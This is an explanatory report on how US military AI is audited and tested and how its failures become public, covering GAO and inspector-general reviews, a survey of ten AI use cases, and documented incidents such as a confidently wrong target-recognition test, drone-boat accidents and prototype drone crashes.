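Congress decides most of what GAO examines. A statute requires GAO's annual review of costly weapons, two senators requested the April 2026 review of AI purchases, and a Senate committee report called for the October 2026 review of AI safeguards. GAO has a general legal right to see agency records and can go to court if an agency withholds them.

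The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) can start a review without a request. It did so in September 2024 with Maven, the Pentagon's best-known image recognition programme, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, a June 2026 memo to officials, cites the office's legal right to whatever personnel and materials it judges necessary. The same law lets the Secretary of Defense stop a review that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though the inspector general must then inform Congress.

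Auditors and inspectors general don't normally run their own weapons trials, so they depend on what testers recorded. If the test plan for a vehicle-detection system left out snow, an auditor might notice the gap but would have no data on how many vehicles the system misses in snow.

GAO and the DoD inspector general both show the department a draft before they publish, and both must respect its decisions on what is classified or controlled. GAO can issue a restricted report and a public version without the sensitive facts. The inspector general may post a whole report, a redacted copy or just a title. A "redacted" label doesn't necessarily mean that test results are missing. In DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) governance of AI, which has "redacted" in its file name, the blanks seem to cover only contact details.

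For some classified reports, the public gets only a title and a notice that no redacted version exists. Readers can request these reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified information. Inspectors general must summarise their work for Congress every six months, and an unclassified summary sometimes reveals part of a classified report.

### Who oversees responsible AI

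*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is GAO's most detailed recent review of military AI. It covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. The CDAO leads that effort. The Pentagon created the office by merging four older organisations, and it began work in February 2022.

The CDAO writes guidance and offers training and tools, but the services and agencies are responsible for applying them. Its toolkit for checking whether a project follows the department's AI principles is voluntary. The CDAO therefore has much less authority than the test office, which must approve the test plans of every programme on its list.

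Officials told GAO that the task of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while streamlining policy barriers. Rigorous testing and faster adoption can conflict, because a bad test result may mean delaying the system. In August 2025 the CDAO also stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before development.

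### Ten systems out of 378

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, and that the true number was probably higher. A use case is one specific application of AI, such as finding vehicles in drone video. Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use case each: the five armed services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), three of the projects included weapons for target recognition and counter-camouflage.

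| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the department's Responsible AI tenets | Four said their case had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

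The tenets are six priorities that the Deputy Secretary set in 2021. The first answer matters because testers plan their trials around requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do. If no requirement reflects a tenet, testers may have no reason to measure whether the system follows it. But the answer doesn't show that anyone skipped testing, because a system could have a strict accuracy requirement that the survey respondent didn't connect with the tenets.

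Three of the ten respondents could not say whether anyone would keep monitoring their system's outputs. This is more worrying for AI than it would be for a truck, because a model can get worse after fielding as conditions change.

Two survey respondents described obstacles to testing. One, from the Marine Corps, said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive military AI has to run. The other, from the Air Force, said companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

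The survey is weak evidence about the department as a whole. It covered ten of 378 cases, less than 3 per cent, and GAO cautioned that the findings don't generalise. The findings also rest on the organisations' own answers rather than on tests by GAO. GAO published the results 14 months after the survey closed, although it updated its descriptions of the cases to March 2026. None of the review's key takeaways concerns how well any of the ten systems worked.

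### A council that stopped meeting

The Pentagon relies on a Responsible AI Working Council to coordinate its many organisations on these issues. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk.

Officials from four organisations said the council could have helped with problems they ran into while it was not meeting. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 implementation plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and struggled to learn what others were doing. The council started meeting again in the month that GAO's survey closed, though the two events may be unrelated. It still has no charter to set its duties or how often it meets, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

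The division that runs the programme was also short-staffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured. The January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI first" force, but by April 2026, nearly four years after the department published its implementation plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished.

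GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. GAO lists both as open and has not yet confirmed what the department did.

The department has been slow to act on similar advice, so GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering it to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. One was to set a timetable for defining who belongs to the AI workforce. The department partly agreed and said in August 2024 that it would assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. Until it defines that workforce, it will struggle to count the people who can test AI. It has acted on other advice, and GAO was satisfied with the process the department set up in 2024 to review its AI strategy every year.

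### Testing policy, purchases and weapons

GAO's December 2025 review of testing policy, which made the 13 recommendations described earlier, examined written rules, not the results of particular tests. Some of its advice would help with AI in particular. For example, testers who join a programme at the start can ask for access to the model and its training data before the department signs a contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not fully carried out a series of recommendations made since 2022 on testing, acquisition and engineering policy.

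GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases, four of them at the Pentagon, across four departments and agencies, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. None of the four organisations systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because its policies didn't require it. GAO gave contract terms on testing and data rights as examples of what they could learn from each other. A contracting officer who found that a company's terms prevented proper testing would have had no standard way to warn the next buyer. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

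To pick cases from civilian agencies, GAO started with the lists of AI uses that they publish. The Pentagon doesn't have to submit such a list, as GAO noted in its review of generative AI, so the auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 defence activities. That number and the later count of 378 don't measure growth, because they come from different sources and may define an AI use differently. Both became public through GAO, whose reviews are one of the few ways for people without a clearance to learn how many AI projects the Pentagon has.

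The July assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, including the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-4C Triton patrol aircraft, an unmanned surface vessel and the Orca unmanned submarine. It concentrates on cost, schedule and how programmes develop their technology. AI and autonomy don't appear in its summary or table of contents, and "AI" is not in its list of abbreviations. Most programmes get one or two pages, based on documents, interviews and a questionnaire to the programme office.

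Some of its findings still bear on AI. GAO looked at 23 programmes on the middle tier, the shortened purchasing route. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered that route with immature technologies. In an AI programme, testers could then have to evaluate a model that developers were still changing substantially. GAO also found that few programmes had tested a complete physical prototype in an operational environment while linking it to a digital twin or similar engineering data. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system that engineers update with data from the real one. Such a link could help testers check whether their simulations of an autonomous vehicle match its behaviour.

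### What the inspector general has reviewed

The inspector general's November 2024 report on how the CDAO develops AI strategy and policy is now mostly of historical interest. DoD OIG found that the office's founding charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. More than 60 policy documents still named one of the CDAO's four predecessors as their owner, and its draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, which left both worried that their duties overlapped.

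The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It accepted that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but denied that the lack of an implementation plan was the reason. The charter has since appeared (GAO cited it in October 2026), but the inspector general's June 2026 memo listed the 2024 review among those with recommendations still open.

The inspectors had also planned to assess how the CDAO bought and developed AI products. Once they found that basic policies were missing, they limited the evaluation to strategy and policy and said they would consider a separate one on products. That was a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it meant that the review most likely to examine the CDAO's own AI tools didn't cover them.

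Three other reviews dealt with AI and autonomous systems more directly, and the inspector general classified all of them.

| Subject | Completed | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Language software at defence intelligence agencies | August 2023 | Title |
| CDAO strategy and policy | November 2024 | Nearly the whole report |
| Drones and other autonomous systems in the Replicator initiative | September 2025 | Title |
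| Maven at the NGA | February 2026 | Title, and a summary by the NGA's inspector general |

Replicator was a plan to field thousands of unmanned systems by August 2025, most of them cheap enough that commanders could accept losing some, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined whether selected systems could meet the needs of US forces in the Pacific, which is close to the question an operational test should answer. The question appears in the report's title, but the public can't read the findings.

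The public information on the Maven review offers much less than an unclassified summary can. Maven uses computer vision to detect, label and track objects and people in images and video from aircraft and satellites. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) said on its website that it had not posted a redacted version of its report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. A government-wide site for such reports lists one open recommendation from the evaluation, but the space for the recommendation's text contains only the words "Report is Classified".

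The NGA's inspector general worked on the same evaluation and published an account of that recommendation. According to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency should set up a formal process for fielding and maintaining Maven's AI, with milestones and a way to rank users' requests. The inspectors found "significant progress" in bringing Maven into the agency's operations but no formal process for prioritizing its AI capabilities. This information seems unlikely to help an enemy, and since the NGA's inspector general could publish it, the other inspector general probably could have too.

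The summary doesn't include precision, recall or the number of trials. The classified report may not include them either, because the inspectors set out to assess how well the agency had integrated and fielded Maven, not how often the software mislabels objects.

More reviews are under way or planned. In late 2025 DoD OIG (2025) announced an evaluation of how effectively the military had introduced AI into the medical screening of recruits. The results may be easier to publish because the subject is less sensitive than targeting. In April 2026 DoD OIG (2026) announced an evaluation of training for the Joint Fires Network, which helps forces share targeting information. Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* reports that the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) have also planned a review of the NSA's use of AI to process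 intercepted communications. NGA OIG lists three other projects for which even the objective is classified, including one on the agency's support for targeting.

The Army, Navy and Air Force also have their own auditors general, who receive copies of the Pentagon inspector general's AI reports. None of these auditors appears to have published a review of an AI system in 2025 or 2026.

### Do audits ever say how often a system failed?

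Some older audit reports include specific test findings. GAO's 1997 report on the Pentagon's test office gave the number of friendly-fire cases for two versions of the Apache helicopter, and in 1983 GAO told senators that the F/A-18's range was too short. In both cases, military testers had already measured the problem, and the auditors brought it to public attention. No public review of military AI includes a comparison nearly as specific as the one for the Apache.

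A partial counterexample from the CDAO's own work is an audit of Advana, a platform that gathers data from 437 Pentagon systems for analysis. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the inspector general found that the CDAO's office had not put in place several required controls on the links between Advana and those systems. Such controls help ensure that data arrive complete and unaltered, and errors in the data could affect any model that uses them. The finding is about an actual system, but it concerns missing safeguards and doesn't include a count of wrong results.

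The public audits mostly describe process, staffing and policy, partly because the three inspector-general reviews that dealt most directly with AI and autonomous systems are classified. Auditors may still look at performance in work that the public can't read.

The findings on process are also useful because an error rate exists only if somebody defined an error, ran enough trials and kept the results. When an office hasn't identified its system's risks or doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it, there may be no reliable error rate for auditors to find. The test office's difficulties add to the problem, because GAO could compare the two Apaches only after that office had insisted on testing them side by side.

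What GAO reports also depends on how Congress words its request. The Senate committee asked GAO to review, among other things, how the Pentagon was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI, and GAO did so. A committee could instead ask for the number of trials and the four error counts for each of ten systems, and GAO would have the legal right to look for them. The department could still keep the exact figures for a target recognition model out of the public version, but it would find it harder to justify withholding the number of trials, or the fact that nobody had run any.

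## What test failures have become public, and how?

Auditors have published almost nothing on how often military AI is wrong. The public has learned of some failures because generals mentioned them in speeches, soldiers filmed them, or reporters obtained internal memos and test summaries. Ten incidents from 2021 to 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Most were crashes or breakdowns, and the known problem was a wrong answer from an AI system in only three.

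### Wrong answers from AI systems

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its performance collapsed with data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

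The experimental target-recognition AI was now right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes Simpson, who called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who relied on that confidence would expect 90 of every 100 labels to be right, when only about 25 would be. Low accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence were also low, because software can pass low-confidence images to a person. Simpson's account is unusually candid, but it omits the number of images tested, so readers can't judge how reliable the 25 per cent figure is.

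Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent, so the invented Army model has a real counterpart. The human score gives readers a baseline, but a single percentage doesn't separate missed tanks from false alarms. Maven's developers have also had more than two years since then to retrain it.

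The third case concerns decision support in DASH-2, an Air Force exercise where AI tools and human staff planned strikes on the same targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

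The number of AI plans that wouldn't have worked matters more than how quickly the AI produced them. If an officer needs five minutes to check each AI plan, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff spent writing their own three. A fair comparison would also need the share of the staff's plans that were unworkable.

### Three accidents with drone boats

The Navy had three accidents with drone boats in three months of 2025. In May it was trying to launch 30 of them when boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, rejected their commands and automatically idled. Personnel worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. It is unclear how many of the 30 failed, but The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling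 Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at more than a dozen.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors disagreed in a routine follow-up report, which the newspaper saw. They accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. Their report is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint to a reporter because they wrote it for colleagues.

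The idling may have been a sensible response to somebody's configuration error, because a boat that stops when it can't accept its commands is safer than one that carries on at speed. Anduril later attributed the episode to a software fault and said its engineers had fixed it before testing resumed.

On 23 June a drone boat under tow in a California harbour accelerated past its support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Sources told DefenseScoop about the accident, and the Navy command responsible then confirmed it (DefenseScoop, *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy command said the drone boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It paused the activity for a safety stand-down and added new procedures, but didn't answer when asked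 whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command.

In August 2025 Reuters identified the drone's maker as BlackSea, which the Navy had declined to confirm. In March 2026 the blog Isegoria published an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* under the title *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). According to Manson, the crew had set the drones' engines to neutral and turned off their autonomy mode for the tow. The accident therefore happened before the Navy had started testing the software's behaviour at sea, which it had come to do.

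In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during an event meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled vessel's side at speed, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival makers, BlackSea and Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

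The Navy and both companies declined to comment. A person with direct knowledge blamed the June and July accidents on human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. No named official has confirmed that explanation. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. Nobody has publicly explained the pause, so it does not establish that L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

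The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. In April 2025, the Navy's purchasing office for small unmanned vessels announced on LinkedIn a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats. The later accidents became public through sailors' reports, unnamed sources and videos rather than through a Navy announcement.

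GAO finished a classified audit of the Navy's autonomous systems in March 2025, two months before the first of these accidents, so the audit can't have covered them. GAO later issued a public version, *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems*, which leaves out classified details of the systems and of the Navy's plans for them.

### Two crashes from an Air Force test summary

In November 2025 a military aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Anduril Altius, a small winged drone that can carry munitions, to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards a second Altius spiralled to the ground in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Air Force test summary that records both crashes. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration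 took place but declined to say more.

Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but didn't say how those flights had gone. Reuters couldn't find out how many had failed.

The failure rate depends heavily on the missing number of comparable flights. If the two crashes were the only failures in 200 such flights, the failure rate in that sample would be 1 per cent, and testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 3 per cent. If there were only 20 flights, the sample rate would be 10 per cent and the upper limit about 28 per cent. The flights have to be comparable because hours flown after a ground launch provide little evidence about a drone dropped from an aircraft.

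A company blog post gave more detail about a different problem, a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. According to the post, as relayed by Martin Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, engineers fixed the fault and an Altius flew successfully two days later. The account is a useful record of the fix and retest, but it doesn't explain why a drone fell 8,000 feet.

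An earlier Anduril failure became public in January 2025, when an Instagram account run by an Army veteran posted a video of a Ghost X, a small uncrewed reconnaissance helicopter, spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers. Reuters traced the footage to an Army exercise in Hohenfels, Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

The official response was more informative here than in most of the other cases. An Army spokesman, Major Geoffrey Carmichael, said the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude but that units wanted better "power management in extreme cold". The services could reasonably have withheld such a specific detail about a weakness.

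According to an Anduril blog post, one brigade had flown the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties, and had "performed 300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. Anduril didn't give the number of crashes, so these figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The 300 percent figure is harder to interpret, because the post, as Chomsky relays it, doesn't define effectiveness or show that the other units were similar in skill and equipment.

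### The Army's security memo

Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building the Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, or NGC2, which is meant to connect commanders, units and weapons through shared software. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, signed an internal memo on the security of an early prototype. Mark Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo's finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance".

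Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data on the NGC2 prototype, that nobody was logging what users did, and that several third-party applications had serious vulnerabilities. The lack of logs made the other faults worse, because investigators would have had no record of what an intruder had opened or changed. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could gain "persistent undetectable access".

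The memo became public in early October, when BNN Bloomberg (2025) and other outlets reported on it. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said staff had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, according to The Sunday Guardian. These replies are consistent with the memo, since the prototype could have had serious faults on 5 September and far fewer a month later, and the vulnerable applications could belong to someone other than Palantir.

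On 30 September, after Chiulli had signed the memo but before it leaked, Anduril published an article praising NGC2's performance in a live-fire exercise in which soldiers fired 26 missions with howitzers. Until the leak, the public had this favourable account but not the memo. The article may be entirely accurate, since it covered whether the platform helped gunners and not the memo's subject, whether an enemy could get into the system, which testers would count under survivability.

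The memo is relevant to AI because a model on such a platform can give bad advice if an intruder alters the data it uses. However, the memo doesn't describe a mistake by a trained model.

### A prototype combat drone crashes in 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in California. The maker, General Atomics, disclosed the crash that day in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) and paused flight tests. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Defense One (2026) reported that the company and the Air Force investigated together and that flights resumed just over six weeks after the crash.

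General Atomics attributed the mishap to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). An autopilot needs both figures to work out how much to move the control surfaces, and shortly after take-off there is little height in which to recover from a mistake. The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the autopilot was newly designed for this prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026).

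This is the only one of the ten incidents in which the maker announced the failure at once and later published a specific cause and a correction. The company had reason to announce it quickly, since the loss of such a prominent prototype would have been hard to hide. The company was reporting on its own software, and its account doesn't give the number of flights before the crash or describe how engineers tested the correction. The account also doesn't show that a trained model was involved, since an ordinary autopilot can make the same error.

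### Is failure what testing is for?

Among the makers, Anduril has defended its test failures most fully. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote in a blog post, adding that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year. It compared its setbacks to the explosions of SpaceX's Starship rocket and accused reporters of picking out anomalies. It also quoted the view that "an 85 percent solution" in troops' hands today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. The Pentagon similarly described its boat tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

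A programme that never fails in development is probably running easy tests. The Javelin's failed launches were a testing success because they exposed a problem the Army could still fix. If every leaked crash damages a company's reputation or a programme's budget, engineers will have a reason to plan easier tests.

The argument fits some of the ten incidents better than others. The YFQ-42A was an early prototype at a company airport, where a crash is an acceptable part of learning. The Altius was already in service. Anduril had described it as battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine. The company's founder delivered the first batch to Taiwan in August 2025, three months before the crashes. Anduril also says it pushes its systems to the limit, but the first Eglin test checked something basic, whether the drone could fly after an aircraft released it.

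A failure on an empty range costs money, but some failures also endanger people. The boat that capsized in June put someone in the water, and the Ghost X came down near soldiers. The four sailors objected to safety violations and bad guidance from the company, not to failure itself.

The "85 percent solution" needs a definition too. A drone that completes 85 per cent of its reconnaissance flights could be good value, but software that picks the right target 85 per cent of the time would be wrong in about one case in seven. An iterative approach also depends on recording each fault, correcting it and testing again. Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command office, said of NGC2 that the company was "not waiting to create some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). That can be a good way to build software,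 but outsiders can't tell whether it is reducing the number of faults unless someone publishes results from successive versions.

### How each failure became public

The table sorts the incidents by how the public first learned of them and shows how many of the eight items of a useful test report are now known. The scoring is generous, since an item counts if any part of it is public from any source.

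| Route | Incident | Items known, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Test-office report, audit or published accident inquiry | None of the ten | – |
| Official's remark | Target recognition test, 2021 | 3: conditions, error rate, unfamiliar inputs |
| Official's remark | DASH-2 planning tools, 2025 | 1: conditions |
| Figures in a press report | Maven and human analysts, 2024 | 2: conditions, error rate |
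| Leaked document | Idle drone boats, May 2025 | 3: number of boats, severity, correction |
| Leaked document | NGC2 security memo, September 2025 | 3: version, severity, corrections |
| Leaked document | Altius crashes, November 2025 | 2: conditions, severity |
| Unnamed sources | Capsized support boat, June 2025 | 3: conditions, severity, correction |
| Video | Ghost X crash, January 2025 | 4: number of flights, conditions, severity, correction |
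| Video | Drone-boat collision, July 2025 | 2: conditions, severity |
| Company statement | YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | 3: conditions, severity, correction |

No incident scores above four, and none has a figure for how well operators caught the machine's mistakes. Severity is known for every crash, breakdown and security fault, but not for any of the three cases of wrong answers. Both error rates come from recognition software.

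This is probably because many people see a boat fly over another boat, and it makes a striking video. A wrong label on a screen leaves nothing to film, and the analyst who accepts it may never learn that it was wrong. Leaks are therefore likely to reveal failures of engines, rotors and control software much more often than errors by trained models, even if the model errors are more common.

The empty first row is weak evidence because these incidents come mainly from news coverage, which favours stories that reporters broke themselves. A systematic search of test-office reports, audits and accident files might find more.

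### Why leaks give no failure rate

The number of failures the public hears about depends on three things: the number of tests *N*, the share of tests that fail *p*, and the share of failures that become public *q*. On average,

public failures = *N* × *p* × *q*

Suppose four failures of a drone become public. The company may have run 1,000 tests with a failure rate of 2 per cent, or 40 tests with a failure rate of 50 per cent, with one failure in five leaking in either case. The first drone is far more reliable, but a reader of the news can't tell which one the company has. The public doesn't know all three numbers for any of the ten incidents.

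For the same reason, these incidents can't be used to judge which company's equipment is worse. Anduril appears in four of the ten, but it also runs many tests, and its $30.5 billion valuation makes it attractive to reporters. A smaller company with worse equipment could have no public failures because no reporters follow it.

Leakers also have motives. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press is "what happens when you disrupt an industry", and suggested that rivals were trying to knock the company down. Rivals may be involved, and that would affect which failures leak and when, but it wouldn't make an Air Force test summary or the sailors' report false. Anduril has also acknowledged several of the incidents. Announcements by companies and the services are biased the other way, towards successes. Nobody knows how strong either bias is, so averaging the two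 sets of stories wouldn't produce an unbiased estimate.

Counting news stories can count the same failure more than once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that gathers press articles about AI incidents. Its entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) includes articles from several outlets about the same crashes. The entry's explanatory notes also treat the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems, although Anduril traced the Ghost X crash to a rotor.

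The leaks show that the armed forces had written records of some of these failures before reporters asked about them. The Air Force had its test summary, the Navy had the sailors' report and the Army had Chiulli's memo. If the services published how many tests were behind such records and how many failed, readers could calculate a failure rate without learning why any drone crashed.

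## What does Congress receive that the public does not, and why?

Members of Congress can learn about failed tests from official reports. The law entitles their committees to the test office's findings on major weapons, and the committees can order reports on almost any other system. The government does not release most of these documents. For the ones most relevant to AI in 2025, the public record contains only a title and the word "Complete".

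### How test results reach Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger* lists the test office's main reports to Congress. Henninger, whom the President nominated in 2025 to run the office, gave the list in written answers to senators. Committees also order other reports and hold briefings and hearings.

| Channel | What requires it | Who receives it | What the public gets |
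|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Title 10, section 139 | The Secretary and Congress | An uncontrolled version, off the office's open website since July 2026 |
| Report before full-rate production | Title 10, section 4171 | The Secretary and the defence committees | No version required |
| Early fielding report | Title 10, section 4171 | The Secretary and the defence committees | No version required |
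| Live-fire report | Title 10, section 4172 | The defence committees | No version required |
| Reports that committees order | A defence act, or a committee's written report on a bill | The committees that the text names | Often only the title |
| Briefings and closed hearings | A committee's request | Members and cleared staff | Usually nothing |
| Open hearings | A committee's decision | Anyone | Testimony and a transcript |

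The yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons and the notices of waivers also go to the defence committees, but there is no clear requirement to publish them. Any of these documents can be secret in whole or in part. For example, the test office classifies its entire annual assessment of missile defence, and a waiver notice may have a secret annex. Members of Congress can read classified reports because of the office they hold, but their staff need a security clearance.

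The early fielding report covers weapons that troops receive before the full-rate production decision. It can reach Congress early but contain little evidence. DOT&E judged some of its 2025 evaluations inadequate or only partly adequate, and one reason it gave was a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

Committees often give agencies orders in the written report that explains a bill. These orders aren't law, but agencies usually comply because the same committees decide their budgets. In August 2024 the U.S. Senate Appropriations Committee included one in its report on defence spending. If a shortage of resources forced a service to depart from an approved test plan, the official in charge of the purchase had 30 days to tell the defence committees which tests could not go ahead and what it would cost to run them later. The order applied to systems bought by any route, so it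 also covered programmes that are not on the test office's list.

Committees can be just as specific about failures. In the same text, the senators told the managers of the military's health records system to report monthly on all open incidents, and quarterly on patient safety incidents and what they had done about them. For Advana, the CDAO's data platform, the senators asked for quarterly reports on resources, objectives and purchasing strategy, but not on errors.

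Hearings can have both secret and public parts. In March 2025 a Senate subcommittee heard Pentagon AI officials in closed session before the open hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*. Even testimony for open hearings starts out restricted. Douglas Schmidt, then the Director, gave a House subcommittee a written statement on fighter aircraft (Schmidt (2024)). A notice on the cover prohibited release until the committee approved it, and the committee has since put the statement online.

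### The AI survivability and Joint Fires Network reports

In its 2025 annual report, DOT&E listed six reports to Congress that it had led and completed that year. One, for the Senate Armed Services Committee, is titled "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability". Two more are half-yearly reports on the Joint Fires Network for the Senate Appropriations Committee. The list gives each report's origin, title and status, but not its findings or classification. Nothing else from these three reports appears to be public. DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary* has a similar list for the year before.

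The request for the AI report most likely came with the armed services committee's 2025 defence bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* dates the committee's report on that bill to 8 July 2024. For an AI-enabled system, survivability could include resistance to cyberattacks, corrupted training data and objects disguised to fool the model. The AI report's title suggests that it covers how to test for this resistance, not how particular systems performed. If so, withholding all of it from the public would be hard to justify, because the Pentagon has already published a manual and a guidebook on testing AI. The report might also describe gaps in the test ranges that an enemy could use, and it would be reasonable to remove those passages.

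A report that only Congress receives may be unclassified and remain unpublished simply because nobody has a duty to post it. The statute that POGO invoked to get the annual reports back online covers reports required by law, so it probably doesn't cover one requested only in a committee's text. Congress could close this gap by adding a one-sentence publication requirement to each request. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would have required a Pentagon report on AI risks and the publication of an unclassified summary within 30 days.

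The Joint Fires Network connects the sensors, weapons and decision-making tools of US forces and their partners so they can find and attack targets faster. The Pentagon sees it as central to future high-end warfare, according to *Congress eyes $400 million expansion for Pentagon's Joint Fires Network* (Sherman, 2025). It is unclear how much of the network depends on trained models, but AI decision aids would need a network like this to be useful in the field.

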